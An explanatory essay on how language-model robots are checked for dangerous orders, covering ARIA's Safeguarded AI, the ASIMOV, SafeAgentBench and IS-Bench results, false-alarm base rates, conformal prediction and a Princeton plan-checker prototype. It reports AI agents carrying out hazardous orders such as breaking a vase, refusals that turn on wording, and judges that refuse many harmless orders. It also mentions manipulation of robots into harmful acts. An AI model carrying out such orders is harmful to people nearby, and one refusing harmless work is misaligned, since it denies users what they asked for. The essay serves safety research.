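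Dalrymple and colleagues had already given a partial answer. A world model need only cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where it is uncertain it should allow for more than can really happen. Supporters of the approach add that the rarity of formal proofs in the past is weak evidence about the future, because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics.

This answer works well for a robot arm. The SARA shield, for example, needs only a maximum speed for the human body, not a model of muscles or intentions.

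The same answer works badly for a system that designs medicines. Nobody knows a simple limit that contains everything a new molecule might do in the body, so a model that accounted for every possible effect would rule out nearly every molecule. Easier proofs wouldn't help, because the missing knowledge is about biology. A household robot is in between. Its movements are easy to bound, but a complete specification would have to cover hazards such as a pan left on the stove or a toy left on the stairs.

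### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, first led by Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to combine world models with proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI systems. One part of the programme would create a language for models, specifications and proofs. Another would develop the machine learning, and ARIA planned to give a single non-profit organisation £18 million to do this. The third would test the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

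According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency moved the programme away from its planned machine-learning work in late 2025 and expanded the work on the language and tools. It then made cybersecurity the main focus of the applications. Nora Ammann now directs the programme and has written a new version of its thesis. ARIA says that the core mission, a mathematical toolkit for assuring AI, is unchanged, and that the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. It still has to make the tools easy for outsiders to use.

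Whatever ARIA's reasons were, the new fields suit formal proof better than the old ones. People write the rules of a program or a chip design themselves, so a verifier can be given almost all of them. Proofs about code have also become much easier to produce since 2024. Success in these fields would be useful, but it would not answer Dickson's objection about the physical world.

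## Can a robot that takes orders in ordinary language recognise a dangerous one?

A robot that takes orders in ordinary language can recognise many dangerous ones, especially if the wording makes the danger obvious. It is much less reliable when the danger depends on what is in the room or appears only after the robot has started work.

Following the order "Put the cube in the container" hurts nobody if the cube is aluminium and the container is a crate, but it might hurt somebody if the cube is uranium or the container is a pan of hot oil. Unlike a program and its input, the words of an order don't contain everything that determines the result.

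*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense rules such as not serving peanuts to somebody with a nut allergy. Nobody could list all of these rules, and some depend on the robot's job. In one of the paper's examples, grasping a chainsaw to cut the leg of a table makes sense for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing up after dinner.

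### From the order to the motors

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, divides the work between models. As Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, a reasoning model interprets the order, monitors the room and plans the steps. An action model then turns each step and the camera images into motor commands. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, add that the reasoning model calls the action model as a tool, much as a coding agent runs a command. A robot that works near people also needs a separate safety controller.

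| Stage | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model interprets the order | Whether the words, the picture and any written rules suggest danger | What the cube is made of, if both kinds look alike |
| Reasoning model plans the steps | Whether the steps are in a safe order and within the robot's limits | A wrong assumption about an object, which makes a dangerous plan look harmless |
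| Action model moves the arm | Little, unless its training covered the hazard | Dangers that the camera doesn't show |
| Safety controller filters the motion | Distance, speed and contact force | What the robot is carrying, and why |

A command filter could keep the arm at a safe speed and distance as it carried uranium to the container. The reasoning model might identify the uranium, but it can't guarantee that the arm's elbow will miss a person nearby. Only the top-level models interpret what an order means, and nobody can yet prove that their judgements are right.

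### Judging a written scenario

The simplest way to test a model is to describe a situation and ask whether an action would be dangerous. Sermanet and colleagues built the first version of ASIMOV, a set of such tests, from hospital injury reports and from photographs that an image model had altered to add hazards. The model is given a situation and an instruction, and it answers whether the instruction is undesirable. Its score is the share of its answers that match the human labels.

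The best score was 84.3%, so about one answer in six was wrong. This isn't quite an error rate for danger, because people can find an instruction undesirable without thinking it will injure anyone.

The model reached that score with a "constitution", a list of written rules placed before the question. Sermanet and colleagues had a model write the rules, then look for situations in which a rule gave the wrong result and amend it. For instance, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. The amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm instead. Amending rules this way raised one constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

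*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. One of its 319 written scenarios comes from a report about a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury and its severity, then judge what would happen if the robot immediately told the grandmother. Five people labelled each scenario, and the team dropped scenarios where the labellers disagreed too much. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous cases that a robot in a home would have to handle.

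GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, which matters more for a robot. The top scores were 74% for judging how an action would affect the risk and 66% for predicting how severe an injury to expect afterwards. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 38% and 34%.

The models were also less accurate when given a video instead of a written description. Accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. A robot gets its information mostly from cameras, so the scores on written descriptions overstate how well these models would recognise danger at work.

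A third part of the test covers the robot's own limits. A model might be told that each arm can lift 10 kilograms, that anything from 10 to 20 kilograms needs both arms, and that the robot can't lift more. It is then shown a picture and has to point to the objects the robot may pick up. The best general-purpose model pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% of cases, and the worst in 75%. After training on only 200 more examples, one of Google's robotics models made this mistake less often than any of the general-purpose models, so some of these mistakes are probably easy to correct.

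### Refusing a dangerous order

A model may recognise a danger in a quiz but still cause it when following an order. Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SafeAgentBench* with 450 hazardous tasks and 300 harmless ones in a simulated home. They ran nine robot agent designs on OpenAI's GPT-4. The prompts didn't mention safety, and each agent could either refuse an order such as "Break the vase" or plan the steps to carry it out.

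The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the 300 detailed hazardous orders, and six of the nine agents refused none. When Yin and colleagues checked the state of the simulated objects afterwards, the worst agent had carried out 60% of the hazardous orders. When they used GPT-4 to judge whether each plan would work, the highest success rate was 69%. People agreed with GPT-4's judgements about 90% of the time.

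Refusals depended heavily on wording. Another 100 tasks each came in four versions, from the concrete "Placing eggs in the microwave and turning it on" to the very general "Causing harm to property". One agent refused 10% of the most concrete orders and 63% of the most general ones. GPT-4 apparently reacted to words like "harm" and "explosion" more readily than it worked out what happens to an egg in a microwave. But someone who wants a hot egg will give the concrete order, which contains no such words.

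An agent can also look safe because it is incompetent. One design refused none of the hazardous orders but carried out only 16% of them. To separate caution from bad planning, Yin and colleagues compared each agent's results on hazardous tasks with its results on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If an agent completes 70% of the harmless tasks it accepts and 50% of the hazardous ones, they attribute the 20-point difference to deliberate failure. By this estimate, bad planning prevented more harm than caution did in all nine designs. Improving an agent's planning would therefore make it more dangerous unless it also became more cautious.

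GPT-4 is old, and newer models may refuse more often. When the team tried Gemini 2.5 Pro, it did much better than GPT-4 on long tasks but only slightly better on the other hazardous orders. The team also used GPT-4 to inspect each planned step and stop the robot if the step looked unsafe. This blocked some hazardous orders, but also many harmless ones. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately manipulate commercial robots of this kind into accepting harmful orders.

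### When the hazard appears halfway through

Many orders are harmless when the robot accepts them but can create a danger as it carries them out. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that cooks food as ordered and leaves a fire hazard behind. The agent should still cook the food, but it has to notice that the burner is on and turn it off afterwards.

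*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 161 household tasks containing 388 hazards. In one, a robot has to put an apple on a plate, and it can see that the plate is dirty only after opening the cupboard. The simulator checks each hazard at the moment it matters, so a robot that wipes the plate after putting the apple on it fails the test, even though the kitchen looks fine at the end.

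InternVL3-78B, an openly available model, finished 71.4% of the tasks but only 32.3% safely, even though its prompt included a general reminder to consider hazards. It dealt with 81.8% of the hazards that needed attention after a risky step, for example by turning off a stove, but only 18.3% of those that needed a precaution beforehand. Every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, finished fewer than 40% of the tasks safely.

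Lu and colleagues then told the models to list the dangers before planning. With another open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the share of precautions taken in time rose from 19.4% to 52.7%. The model also finished fewer tasks:

| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General reminder | Told to list dangers first |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 27.3% | 29.8% |
| Finished unsafely | 39.2% | 19.3% |
| Not finished | 33.5% | 50.9% |

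Unsafe completions fell by half, which is an improvement, but nearly all of the drop came from tasks the robot no longer finished. An unfinished task can also be dangerous, for example if the stove is still on.

Newer tests of action models show a similar gap between finishing a task and finishing it safely. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports on SafeVLA-Bench, which checks simulated tasks from start to finish. Action models that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of attempts. For instance, a robot can put a coffee pot on the burner but hit something else on the way. In another evaluation, a general-purpose model controlled a real robot's gripper directly, and the researchers stopped the trials after unsafe movements damaged the hardware.

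A robot also has to notice the hazard in time. In the video part of ASIMOV-2.0, models had to name the last moment when someone could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by up to 0.75 seconds on average, in which time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres. In July 2026, Hansen and Xu reported an average error of 0.96 seconds for Google's newer reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on a different test. That test included moments such as when to stop pouring coffee, so the figures don't show that the newer model is worse.

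Google's latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, more closely matches what a reasoning model does on a robot. According to Parada, it tests whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu say the new model stops a humanoid when somebody comes near and resumes work when the area is clear. They also say it outperforms other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. These are the developer's own results. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory would still need a safety-rated system.

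### Why most warnings would be false

Sixty per cent of the tasks in SafeAgentBench are hazardous, but nearly every order in a home or a warehouse is harmless. If a robot's error rates stayed the same, a larger share of its warnings would be false alarms in those settings than on the benchmark.

Suppose 1 order in 10,000 is dangerous, and a judge catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million orders, the results would be:

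| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless orders | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 warnings, about 1%, are right. On the tasks in SafeAgentBench, more than 99% of the same judge's warnings would be right. A good score on a benchmark full of dangerous orders is therefore a poor guide to how often a warning will be right in somebody's kitchen.

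If a household gives its robot 50 orders a day, the judge raises a false alarm about every two days, while a dangerous order comes about every 200 days. By then the family has had about a hundred false alarms and has probably stopped reading the warnings. For half the warnings to be right, the judge would have to flag no more than about 1 harmless order in 10,000.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. If both have the same error rates and the robot stops only when both flag an order, together they catch 98% of dangerous orders and flag 0.01% of harmless ones. About half the warnings are then right. But two language models trained on similar text and pictures are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second adds much less.

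How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the robot does next. Refusing 10,000 harmless orders to prevent 99 dangerous ones would make the robot very annoying. Stopping 10,000 times to ask a short question or weigh a cube might be acceptable.

### Asking which cube

If an order has several plausible meanings, the robot can ask which one the person intended. It needs a rule for when to ask, because a language model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Conformal prediction provides one. *Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, 2026), a Princeton project, uses a form of it called KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023.

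Engineers first collect example orders and have people mark the correct meaning of each. The model gives every candidate meaning a probability, and the engineers compute a score for each example:

```
score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct meaning
```

A high score means that the model gave the correct meaning a low probability. Suppose the engineers have 99 examples and want 90% reliability. They use the 90th smallest score as the threshold. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every meaning to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

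For "Put the cube in the container", the model might give a probability of 0.55 to the cube on the table, 0.35 to the cube on the shelf and 0.10 to a box that someone might call a cube. The box is ruled out as too unlikely, but two meanings remain, so the robot asks which cube to move. It would have gone ahead without asking if only one meaning had remained.

The threshold works because, if the new order is drawn in the same way as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 90 places, and in those cases the robot keeps the correct meaning. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities leave more meanings and make the robot ask more often.

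The method guarantees that, at least 90% of the time, the correct meaning is among those the robot keeps. That figure is an average over orders and over possible sets of examples. Glaser and colleagues summarise the method as "If I say I'm confident, I really am", which is too strong, because a robot that goes ahead without asking on half its orders could misunderstand up to 20% of that half and still meet the guarantee.

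If 1 order in 10,000 is dangerous, the robot could misunderstand every dangerous order and still be right 90% of the time overall. Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately on dangerous orders, but they need enough examples. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the orders change, for example because a child starts giving them, or if the correct meaning isn't among the candidates.

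Even a correct interpretation can be dangerous, because the person may mean the uranium cube. The Princeton system therefore also checks whether the chosen meaning is safe. Before that, it uses stored knowledge to discard meanings that are possible but unreasonable. The 90% guarantee covers this extra step only if the engineers include it when they calibrate the system.

### Watching a simulated outcome

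A robot could also generate a video of what would happen and check it before moving. The video model is a learned world model, so nobody has to write down how each object behaves. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) uses Google's video model Veo to test robot controllers this way. Earlier work had mostly simulated scenes similar to those in the training data, but the team argues that video models can be used for every kind of evaluation.

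Estimating a controller's overall success rate is easier than predicting the result of one order. Suppose a controller succeeds in 90 of 100 simulated trials and in 90 of the same 100 trials on a real robot. The simulation has estimated the success rate perfectly, but the ten simulated failures might all be in different trials from the ten real ones. In that case, 10 of the 90 simulated successes would have been failures on the real robot, and all 10 simulated failures would have been successes. To use a simulated video as a safety check, engineers need to know how often it correctly predicts the result of an individual trial, particularly when somebody could get hurt.

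A generated video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. Jindal and colleagues used Veo 3 to make the accident videos for ASIMOV-2.0 and had to remove some that violated the laws of physics. People can filter a benchmark in advance, but a robot in a kitchen would have to decide for itself whether a video was believable.

A video also can't supply a fact the camera didn't record. If an aluminium cube and a uranium cube look the same, the model will generate much the same video for both, with the arm placing a grey cube neatly in the container.

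### Weighing the cube first

The Princeton prototype gets the missing fact by measuring it. In the demonstration, a four-legged Spot robot had to "put the metal cube in the shipping container". There were two cubes, one labelled aluminium and the other uranium. The robot had a scale and a Geiger counter, which detects radiation.

The robot's language model writes a plan as usual, but the plan goes to a separate checker before anything moves. The checker never receives the user's order. It sees only the planned commands, so the user's explanation can't influence it, and it has three possible responses:

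- If the plan is safe and the checker is certain, the robot carries it out.
- If the plan is unsafe, or the checker has no way to verify it, the checker drops it.
- If the checker is uncertain, it selects a physical test, the robot performs it, and the checker looks at the plan again with the result.

A solid aluminium cube with sides of 5 centimetres weighs about 0.34 kilograms, while a uranium cube of the same size weighs about 2.4, so the scale easily distinguishes them. But tungsten has almost the same density as uranium, so a heavy cube might be harmless tungsten. The Geiger counter can distinguish tungsten from uranium.

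To decide whether a test is worth running, the checker estimates the value of the information, which is the probability that the result will change the decision multiplied by how much the change matters. The robot runs the test only if this value exceeds the loss from testing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the cube is uranium, and that the checker would refuse the order without a test. If refusing a harmless order loses 5 units, a perfect test is worth 0.99 × 5, or 4.95 units. A ten-second weighing that loses 0.1 units is clearly worthwhile. A test is worth nothing if the checker would refuse the order whatever the result.

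Measurement also helps with the base-rate problem, because a Geiger counter's errors are mostly unrelated to a language model's. The model's false alarms are much less of a nuisance if a quick measurement can clear most of the cubes it flags.

Glaser and colleagues report no success rates, so their demonstration shows that the procedure can work but not how often it does. The aluminium and uranium cubes are an unusually easy case, since two cheap instruments can tell them apart. No instrument on the robot would reveal that a cup of nuts is meant for a child with an allergy, and people can fit sensors only for hazards they have already thought of.

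A test is also an instruction that can cause harm, so the checker has to judge it as carefully as the order. To weigh the cube, the robot has to pick it up, and if the cube were a glass block full of acid, that could be the most dangerous step in the task. Where possible, the checker should begin with the measurement that disturbs the object least, such as a Geiger counter reading taken near the cube before the robot lifts it.
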